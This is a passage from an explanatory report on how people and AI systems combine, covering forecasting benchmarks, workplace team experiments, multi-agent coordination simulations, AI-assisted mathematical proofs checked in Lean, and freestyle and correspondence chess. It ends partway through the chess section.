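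The market price should therefore have been given more weight than the AI's forecast, but the best weighting depends on the market. On 76 ForecastBench questions drawn from prediction markets, the price scored 0.096 and the AI, which did not see the price, scored 0.085 (lower is better). The best combination of the two on those questions would give the AI more than half of the weight.

On those 76 questions, Alur and colleagues found that searching for news improved the AI's score by 0.031 when it had no market price and by 0.028 when it had one, so almost all of the benefit remained. This seems to contradict their argument that a price strongly reduces the benefit of searching because it already summarizes the news, but with so few questions the result could be chance. A human forecaster who reads the same articles as the AI may share far more of its information than a market price does.

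All these tests used past events, which creates a risk of leaked answers. Suppose a researcher asks a model to forecast, as if it were July 2024, whether Alphabet's stock will reach $190 by December. A search for "Google stock price analysis" may return an article that was updated after the stock reached that price. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked information. They used a language model to detect leaks, and it missed 9 of the 25 leaks in a hand-checked sample of 502 search records. They also tested the AI on 64 live markets, where leaks are impossible, but that was too few to tell whether the AI or the market forecast better.

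### The standings in late 2026

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments on questions that are still open and hides its professional forecasters' answers from the AI entrants. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores for a team of the best AI forecasters, or bots, against a team of professionals. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. A score of −20 means that the bot team's probability was typically about 18% lower than the professionals'.

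| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer 2026 gap is far from significant (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Combining more bots did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

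*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, 2026, a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete individually, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

ForecastBench, a benchmark to which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly adds new questions, shows a similar trend. In its first results, superforecasters clearly beat the best model. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that they were still ahead of GPT-4.5. The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable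 from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AIs are being compared with predictions superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. The Metaculus results also point to near parity, and they do not have this weakness because the professionals answered the same questions as the AIs in the same season.

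Combining human and AI forecasts is promising when the two are about equally accurate. In an earlier test on 498 ForecastBench questions, the AIA system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.111. An equally weighted average of the two would have beaten both if their forecasts typically differed by more than about eight percentage points. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI. The arithmetic supports the idea, but rankings that compare people with machines do not measure the gain from combining them.

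### Copied prices

Many ForecastBench entries are already human-AI hybrids of a sort, because the benchmark gives entrants the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), tested whether entries improved on that price. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none was significantly better after correction for the number of tests. The due-date price is a harsh standard because it reflects ten more days of news than the price entrants were given. But even against the earlier price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than a forecaster who copied it.

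The clearest example is ForecastBench's own models, which were given a good human forecast, the market price, and on balance made it worse, much as clinicians did when they overruled a formula. On an index where always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect forecasts earn 100, the models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to convincingly beating the due-date price. Their margins were 0.022 and 0.017, respectively, and each is significant when tested alone. The superforecasters had also seen a price. If Cassi's system used the price, it has augmented the human crowd, but nobody outside the company can tell how well it would do without that crowd. A good independent forecaster would often agree with a good market, so a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying.

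People can also beat market prices without the help of a published AI forecast. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket on 16 races, with one race still undecided. In the races it highlights, the superforecasters did better because they were more confident than the market in Democrats who won. These gains may reflect one good judgment about the national mood instead of several independent successes.

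### Questions the tournaments don't ask

A forecasting tournament gives every entrant the same questions, so it doesn't measure how well they choose what to ask. Alur and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks include questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings, which matter little to policymakers, and they chose their own questions to be more useful. People may still be better than AI at choosing questions, but AI systems have begun to do part of this work. Cassi's system, for example, breaks each question into smaller ones before it searches.

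Decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AIs significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 still thought AIs were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but they had no current measurement.

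Brier scores barely measure skill at forecasting rare events. If events have a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0% scores only 0.0001 worse on average than one who says 1%, a tiny fraction of Cassi's lead over the market. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, but telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk would take an enormous number of such questions. High scores on these benchmarks therefore do not settle whether people are better than AI at spotting unlikely disasters, which remains an open question.

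People and AIs can also make the same errors, which averaging their forecasts won't correct. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September.

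## AI inside groups of people

In a group, an AI can replace a colleague as well as give advice. Experiments on groups therefore often compare one person who has an AI with two people who don't, which shows whether a team still needs its second person. Most of these experiments did not test the AI alone, so they cannot show complementarity. This limit also applies to creative tasks, where the pooled results were less discouraging for human-AI teams than they were for decisions.

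### One person with AI or two people without it

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) reports an experiment with 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. In mid-2024 they spent a day developing ideas for products, packaging or marketing in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one from research and development (R&D). Expert judges, who did not know who had used AI, rated the proposals from 1 to 10. The table shows how far each group's average quality was above that of people working alone without AI, in standard deviations.

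| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Average quality | Share rated in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well on average as two people without it. Based on the published standard errors, the true difference is between 0.09 in the pair's favor and 0.35 in the individual's, so replacing the colleague with AI lowered quality only slightly at worst.

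Working with a colleague improved proposals by 0.24 among people without AI but by only 0.02 among people with it. This suggests that AI made the second person nearly redundant for an average proposal, but the difference between the two gains is not statistically significant.

AI also supplied some of the expertise that a colleague would normally bring. Among employees who rarely developed new products, pairs without AI did no better than individuals, while individuals with AI scored 0.32 higher. When people worked alone without AI, R&D specialists proposed more technical ideas and commercial specialists more market-focused ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical.

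Pairs without AI tended to write either a technical proposal or a commercial one, perhaps because one member dominated. Pairs with AI wrote more proposals in between. The evidence for this change is weaker, because the pairs without AI scored only slightly above a flat distribution on a measure of how far proposals split into two clusters (0.564 versus 0.556).

### Who produces the best ideas

Procter & Gamble cared most about outstanding ideas, and pairs with AI produced them most often. However, their lead was not statistically significant over either individuals with AI (*p* = 0.061) or pairs without AI (*p* = 0.19).

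A pair also uses twice as much staff time as one person. If two people with AI worked separately, and each had a 7.7% chance of writing a top proposal, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 14.8%, almost the same as the pair's 15.0%. The pair's advantage may therefore come from having two people rather than from their working together.

The benefit of having two separate proposals depends on the company's ability to pick the better one, and AI may make people worse at picking. Participants listed five ideas before choosing one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI. Participants with AI still ended up with better ideas because their lists were better overall.

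The experiment establishes only augmentation, because it did not test the AI alone. In many of the proposals written with AI, the chatbot produced more than three-quarters of the sentences, so it might have scored just as well without the employees.

### How people work with an AI partner

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, had 2,234 online workers make ads for a think tank's annual report, 1,258 of them with an AI agent in place of a human partner and the rest in human pairs. The agent, based on GPT-4o, could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an ad. Ju and Aral did not tell the workers whether their partner was an AI until the end, but about 95% of those with an AI partner guessed correctly.

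People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs. More of their messages were about the task, and fewer were social or emotional. They also made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, because they told the AI what to write.

Each person with AI submitted about 50% more ads than each person in a human pair. Based on the published totals, a person with AI submitted about 5.8 ads, and a person in a human pair about 3.8, or 7.6 per pair. The AI therefore replaced only part of the second person's output. Both members of a human pair had to confirm each ad, which may have slowed them down, so someone working alone might have submitted more than 3.8. Ju and Aral did not test people working alone, so their experiment cannot show even augmentation, only what changes when an AI replaces a human partner.

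Independent raters scored the ads on a seven-point scale. Text from the human-AI teams scored 0.32 points higher than text from human pairs, but the human-AI teams' images scored 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. The human-AI teams' ads had a click rate about 1% lower, with an interval from 6% lower to 4% higher. Cost per click and reading time did not differ significantly either.

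Ju and Aral argue that the AI helped despite this overall tie, since ads with better text got more clicks. They estimate that the AI's better text raised the click rate by about 1%. But ads with well-rated text may also differ in other ways that attract clicks, so the randomized comparison, which shows no gain, is more reliable.

Conversation style may also matter. In human-AI teams, people who kept to the task made better ads, while in human pairs, those who chatted more produced more ads. Since people chose their own style, these patterns could also reflect differences in skill or motivation.

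### A stronger player can weaken a team

Some tasks require partners to adjust to each other from second to second, unlike writing an ad, where a person can wait for the AI or ignore it. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) studied such a task using a Nintendo game in which players collect ingredients and have to avoid bumping into each other. According to Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds, with two teams on the screen at a time, and after six rounds the researchers replaced one member of some teams with the game's built-in AI player.

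In the first round after an AI replaced one of their two members, teams collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that kept both members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last. Playing alone, the AI collected 7.5 ingredients per round and the average person 6.4, so replacing a person with the AI would have raised a team's score by about 9% if solo scores added up.

Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* found that people anticipated each other's movements less well and collided more often when their team had an AI player. All-human teams that shared a screen with an AI player also did worse at first. The losses were concentrated in low- and medium-skilled teams, while teams of the most skilled players did slightly better with the AI.

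Part of the loss may have come from getting a new partner, whether human or AI, because the comparison teams kept the same members. People's attitudes to AI may also have contributed, as 84% of those surveyed preferred a human teammate. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams did worse with a teammate presented as an AI, even though a human expert was secretly controlling it, and the loss was larger on harder tasks.

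The Nintendo experiment measured the AI alone, but only in solo play. Without a team of two AI players, it cannot test for complementarity. Although the AI outplayed 97% of people, it temporarily made teams perform worse than all-human ones, so at first these teams did not achieve even augmentation.

### Better ideas that are more alike

When people had worked with AI, the Procter & Gamble proposals were more similar to one another, and so were the ads. In a Penn State experiment that McAuliffe (2026) describes in *Q&A*, Roger Beaty, Clin Lai and colleagues looked at this more closely by comparing 68 human pairs with 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot. Partners took turns suggesting unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick, and writing stories.

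Human pairs thought of about 10 uses per object and human-AI pairs about 12. The AI's ideas were about four times as long, and they no longer seemed more original once the researchers accounted for length. Human pairs produced more varied ideas, and the gap grew as they went on. This was partly because people themselves came up with more varied ideas when their partner was human. Lai suggests that people may have been less engaged when working with the AI.

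Varied ideas are not necessarily good ones, and McAuliffe's account gives no scores for people or AI working alone. The experiment therefore helps compare human and AI partners in brainstorming, but it provides no evidence about augmentation or complementarity.

AI can narrow a group's ideas without any member noticing. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models* (2024), some people brainstormed with ChatGPT and others with a deck of cards designed to prompt creative thinking. Each ChatGPT user's ideas were about as varied as each card user's, but there was more overlap between the ideas of different ChatGPT users. If each idea is a point in space, the variance of the whole group's ideas has two parts:

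$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within each person's ideas} + \text{variance between people's averages}$$

The AI reduced the second part, which nobody can see from their own list.

A loss of variety can outweigh an improvement in every individual's work. Suppose a company asks 10 employees for one idea each and needs a single outstanding one. If each has a 6% chance of producing one, roughly the rate for individuals at Procter & Gamble, the company has a 46% chance of getting at least one. If AI raises each employee's chance to 8%, the company's chance rises to 57%, provided their ideas stay independent. But if each idea occurs to two employees, the company gets only five different ideas, and its chance falls to 34%.

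Using several AI models may not restore the variety. An article in Neuroscience News describes research in which a single model's answer was typically rated at least as creative as the average person's, but similar ideas recurred across models from different companies. Ju and Aral suggest that people brainstorm without AI first and then use it to develop their ideas. Starting without AI would also protect groups that depend on members making different mistakes, such as the groups of physicians and language models that make diagnoses.

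Similar answers do less harm when a task has one right answer and the AI usually finds it. Variety is useful to a company looking for a new product, but not to one that needs 10 correct invoices.

### One agent each or one for everyone

When everyone in a group has their own AI agent, the agents also have to coordinate with each other. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated this in *Worse Together*, without human participants. Language-model agents acted for invented users who shared a limited resource, such as a clinic's calendar. In some runs one agent served all the users, and in others each user had a separate agent that could message the others.

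The table shows how close the group came to the best achievable result with two models from the AI company Anthropic.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

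In a fourth setting, where agents placed group food orders and booked trips, a single agent honored one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

The failures had different causes. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. With group orders and bookings, the agent that made the final purchase was nearly always sent the special request, but often bought before processing the message. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often had all the facts about an urgent patient but booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

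Agents can also fail by all making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports another simulation, in which groups of nine agents tried to complete eight jobs using shared resources. With one model, groups completed 5.1 jobs on average when every agent's prompt contained the same number, and 7.25 when each contained a different one. Across all groups, agents requested resource A almost equally often in both conditions. The different numbers helped by spreading the choices more evenly within each group.

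Paliskara and colleagues found that suitable rules could remove much of the disadvantage of using separate agents. At the clinic, they told Opus 5 agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95%, above the 84% that a single agent had achieved without these instructions. For group orders and bookings, they reran failed cases and blocked each purchase until the agent had read its messages. With this block, 73% of the failed Opus 5 cases succeeded, compared with 45% in reruns without it.

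Real users might notice that their agent was idle, or settle a conflict by talking to each other. They might also refuse to share one agent, especially if they work for competing companies, because it would see everyone's requests and decide whose to handle first.

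## Mathematicians and scientists working with AI

A research project has more steps than reading a scan or making a forecast, so people and AI can divide the work in more ways. Someone has to choose a question, propose ideas, carry them out, check the result and explain it to others. People still supply most of the famous questions. For example, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers in 2009, and AI proved it in November 2026 (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*).

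AI has gone from helping with ideas to supplying them. In September 2025, Aaronson wrote that AI could help an expert get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later, AI was proving theorems that people had been unable to prove for decades. In mathematics, software now also does much of the checking, but proofs often come out before they have been fully explained.

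### When a computer can check the answer

The first successes came on problems where a program could score every attempt. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes Google DeepMind's FunSearch, in which a language model wrote many short programs and built on the ones that scored best. On a puzzle about choosing as many grid points as possible with no three in a line, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous best of 496. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. For both systems, people chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs.

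Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Every step must follow by fixed rules from axioms or earlier results, and a small program rejects the proof if any step fails. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes Lean certificates as standard for the new AI proofs and much stricter than the checking a journal would normally demand.

When a program can check proofs quickly, an AI can make far more attempts than anyone could read. Suppose each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of producing a valid proof. In 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. Without the checker, someone would have to search thousands of faulty proofs for a valid one.

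Lean also makes perfect selection possible. If a person and an AI both try to prove a set of theorems, the team can keep any proof that Lean accepts. The team beats the AI alone if the person proves at least one theorem that the AI does not, and it achieves complementarity if the AI also proves at least one that the person does not.

A certificate covers only the formal statement, which may not mean what its readers think. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a paper on fluid flow, describes a library of theorems about sequences and functions of time, but the fluid equation enters only through assumptions that the library does not prove. The written version of a proof can also differ from the formal one, so people still have to compare the two. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that Lean's check therefore does not guarantee that the written version is correct.

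A checked proof may also be too long for anyone to read. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Someone reading a line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish.

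### Who did what in 2026

The table shows how people and AI divided the work in four cases. In all of them, people had posed the question.

| Result | Main ideas | Detailed work | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-spanning-tree algorithm | AI | Mostly AI | People |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster's work on fluids | People and AI | Mostly AI, under human direction | Lean |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | AI agents | AI agents | Lean |
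| RSA factoring records | People, in existing software | AI agents | Multiplication |

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. The best algorithm without random choices was very slightly slower. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) present an algorithm that achieves proportional running time without random choices. In a statement that Aaronson quotes, they credit the main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model, 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They themselves carefully verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it.

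Another 2026 paper on spanning trees, *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti*, discloses that AI models checked and reviewed the results, so even when a project doesn't use Lean, people don't always do the checking.

The work on fluids was more collaborative. The Euler equations describe fluids without viscosity, and the Navier–Stokes equations describe fluids with it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to produce blowup when an irregular outside force pushes the fluid. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster spent about a year extending it to smooth forces with Anthropic's agent Claude and OpenAI's agent Codex.

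They described the division of labor in a paper with Matei Coiculescu on a related equation, *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026). Claude identified the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduced its argument. The mathematicians had ideas for adapting it, and the models wrote most of the text, kept track of the constants and translated the proof into Lean. Claude produced one overly complicated version, which the mathematicians simplified partly with ideas from another area of fluid mathematics.

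In November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026) released *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*, a proof that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. They add ever finer waves around a single point. Each wave amplifies the next, and the periods of growth get short enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Anthropic's models wrote the first complete proof from earlier drafts, but it was long and hard to read. The mathematicians then directed a rewrite and replaced parts of the argument with their own ideas.

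Alpöge and Buckmaster also proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations without a force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that people have digested this proof less well than the Euler proof but better than the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The Euler proof is readable. The Navier–Stokes strategy is broadly clear, but the paper needs more work. The Riemann proof exists only in Lean.

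In September, OpenAI proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force, using about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. The official problem has four versions. In two, the goal is to prove that smooth solutions always exist without a force, and in the other two, that they can break down with one. *The Positive Defect Problem* recounts that OpenAI assigned each version to a separate group of agents, so people did not have to guess which versions were true. The agents proved both versions with a force. OpenAI's papers do not describe how the agents worked, so it is hard to judge how much human direction they had.

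AI contributed least to the basic method in the RSA factoring records. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Before September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits long. That month, Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number with the coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number with Claude 16 days later. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used idle machines. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two factors.

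### A discovery that still needs a laboratory

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists use to edit genes. A computer can confirm that the DNA sequences are in the databases, but biologists need experiments to learn what the enzymes do, and their function was still unknown in early October.

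Claude's share of the discovery is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, formerly a doctoral researcher in Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

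If people told the agents which kinds of sequences to look for, then the people supplied the main idea and the agents carried it out. A full record of the instructions would help settle whether people did this, unlike a count of the agents and the hours they worked.

### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

Research judgment, often called taste, is harder to check than a proof. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* divides taste into choosing a problem and choosing how to attack it. Two recent benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on how good AI's taste is.

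*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and AI choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The AI designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so coding skill made little difference. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, a baseline that favors the people.

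*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Another model had written the proposals, and experienced researchers had scored them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. In November, Sarah Wang ran three newer models on the benchmark. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

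With only 92 pairs, a model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 was not clearly better than chance. But its errors may not have been random. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but the published percentages imply that it got only about four of the other 18 right, fewer than guessing would usually produce. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

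The human standard is also less reliable than it appears. Researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals in pairs. Baig and colleagues then kept only judgments that researchers felt strongly about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, so the 77% is agreement on relatively clear cases.

The results of the two benchmarks can both be correct because the benchmarks measure different things. TasteVal scores the results of experiments, while TASTE scores agreement with experts about proposals that nobody has carried out. A model that disagrees with the experts on TASTE may have poor judgment, or it may have detected something they missed. Researchers would have to carry out the proposals to find out which.

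AI can also learn to predict expert decisions. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found that 11 leading models barely beat chance at rating research pitches in management. Models they trained on journals' publication decisions did better than both the leading models and human experts. This training could teach a model what journals accept without teaching it which ideas will prove useful.

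None of these studies tested people and AI making the judgments together, so they can't show complementarity. TasteVal does report results for people alone and AI alone, whereas most accounts of discoveries don't include both.

### Why success stories are not enough

Decades of failed attempts at a famous problem give a rough idea of what people can do alone. Aaronson's wife, for example, spent about two years on the minimum-spanning-tree problem. If people using AI then solve such a problem, augmentation is plausible, but complementarity is much harder to establish because it requires knowing whether the same AI would have failed without human help. Khanna, Putterman and Song's account suggests that 6.2 Astra might have found the main ideas with almost any competent user.

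OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run is closer to a test of AI alone, but comparing it with Alpöge and Buckmaster's work would be unfair because OpenAI used a stronger internal model and thousands of agents. The run may also have used human ideas. In September 2026, Live Science reported Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

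Unreported failures make success stories even less informative. Suppose human-AI teams attempt 1,000 open problems and solve 20, while AIs working alone attempt 100 and solve five. If only the successes are published, the teams seem four times as productive, even though they solved 2% of their problems and the AIs solved 5%. Companies have little reason to publish their failed attempts. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that commercial interest often leads companies to keep key details of AI proofs private.

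A fair test would randomly assign open problems to experts alone, AI alone and experts with AI, and report every attempt. The AI-alone group should get at least as much computing power as the teams. Otherwise, a team might do better only because its human member ran the AI for longer.

### Solving problems and understanding them

Anyone designing such a test would also have to decide what counts as success. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of mathematics' highest honors, argued that AI companies were pursuing the wrong goal. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) accepts that AI can solve major open problems, but its signatories think that solving them is only a means to understanding and a proxy for it. Yicai (第一财经, 2026) reports in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* that they compare famous problems to landmarks, since a solution usually brings new methods that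 others simplify and eventually teach to students. Quickly producing verdicts of "true" or "false" could damage this process.

The medalists also object to hurried announcements that leave no time to identify the new ideas or credit earlier work. They worry about training too, because students develop research skills by working on problems themselves.

Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had already used the Navier–Stokes problem as an example in a post on September 3, five days before OpenAI's announcement. Tao (2026) wrote that an answer would do little for practical work such as weather forecasting, where engineers already know what their simulations can and can't do. He argued that most of the problem's value lay in the methods people might develop to solve it, and that an AI solution that explained little could remove the incentive to develop them.

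Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. He points out that mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and arguments thousands of pages long that nobody can fully absorb. Many people may have to work together to interpret an AI's proof, but the same is true of some human proofs.

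Some answers are also useful before anyone understands how the AI found them. Weis says many organizations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit RSA keys, which is a good reason to replace those keys whether or not the factoring work contained a new idea.

The unforced Euler paper supports Nguyen's view that explanation can come after an AI's proof. But three specialists who already knew the method had to turn the models' long first proof into one that others could follow. The medalists' concern is more serious if AI produces proofs faster than specialists can study them, or if fewer students learn enough to do that work.

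## Complementarity as AI gets stronger

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working together on a task that stayed the same while the computers improved. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov then proposed advanced chess, in which each player can consult a chess program, or engine, during the game. He tied the first such match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Both players had the same software, so the match could not show whether a person with an engine was better than the engine alone.

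### Freestyle chess

Freestyle tournaments came closer to a test because they accepted any mix of people and engines, including engines that played unattended. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs, rated 1685 and 1398, won the 2005 event with three computers and several engines. Some grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points higher. The amateurs won the four-game final 2.5–1.5 against a grandmaster working with a strong colleague and computers.

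Engines on their own did poorly that year. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, scored 3.5 out of 8 without human help and 4 with it, partly because of handling and software errors. Another engine playing alone got further, but ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that a grandmaster with a weaker machine completely outclassed it. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who could consult other engines, beat an older version of Hydra twice in games lasting months, then drew with a stronger version.

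Two years later, human help made less visible difference. Nickel (2007) reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that an unattended engine on 32 processors came first among 112 entrants in a qualifying event. About half of the entrants let their engines play automatically, and engine-only players took five of the ten places in the final, roughly the share expected if human help made no difference. No grandmaster qualified. However, Vasik Rajlich, who had qualified as a centaur (a human-engine team), won the final.

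The best direct comparison comes from a 2014 tournament with 30 entrants. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that centaurs led unattended engines 53.5–42.5 after 18 of 29 rounds. The centaurs had White, which moves first, in more than half of these games.

| Centaurs' color | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |

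With equal numbers of games in each color, these rates would give the centaurs about 54%, which is not significantly different from 50%. The two sides also had different hardware and engines. One private engine on powerful machines won four games against centaurs, lost four and drew 22. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014), a report by one of the players, adds that blunders and missed games affected the standings.

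*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* looked at the moves instead of the results, using a 2013 engine, Stockfish 4, to judge games from the 2005–2008 freestyle events and from engine-only events of the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same moves as Stockfish, but had a slightly higher average error than the engines. Both measures could miss a real human contribution, because Stockfish would mark a good move as an error if it underestimated it.

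In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine finished first and the best centaur finished third. These records suggest that the human advantage shrank between 2005 and 2017, but they don't show when it ended, because none of the tournaments tested the same engine on the same machine with and without a human partner.

### Almost nothing but draws

Correspondence chess players have days to consider a move and may use engines throughout, which should give people their best chance to improve on the engines' play. Before computers, about 39% of games in world championships ended in draws. The table shows the draw rate in recent finals.

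| Year the final began | Share of finished games drawn |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 81.5% |
| 2011 | 88.2% |
| 2013 | 90.1% (by June 2015) |
| 2020 | 87.5% |
| 2022 | 92.6% |
| 2024 | 100% (by August 2026) |

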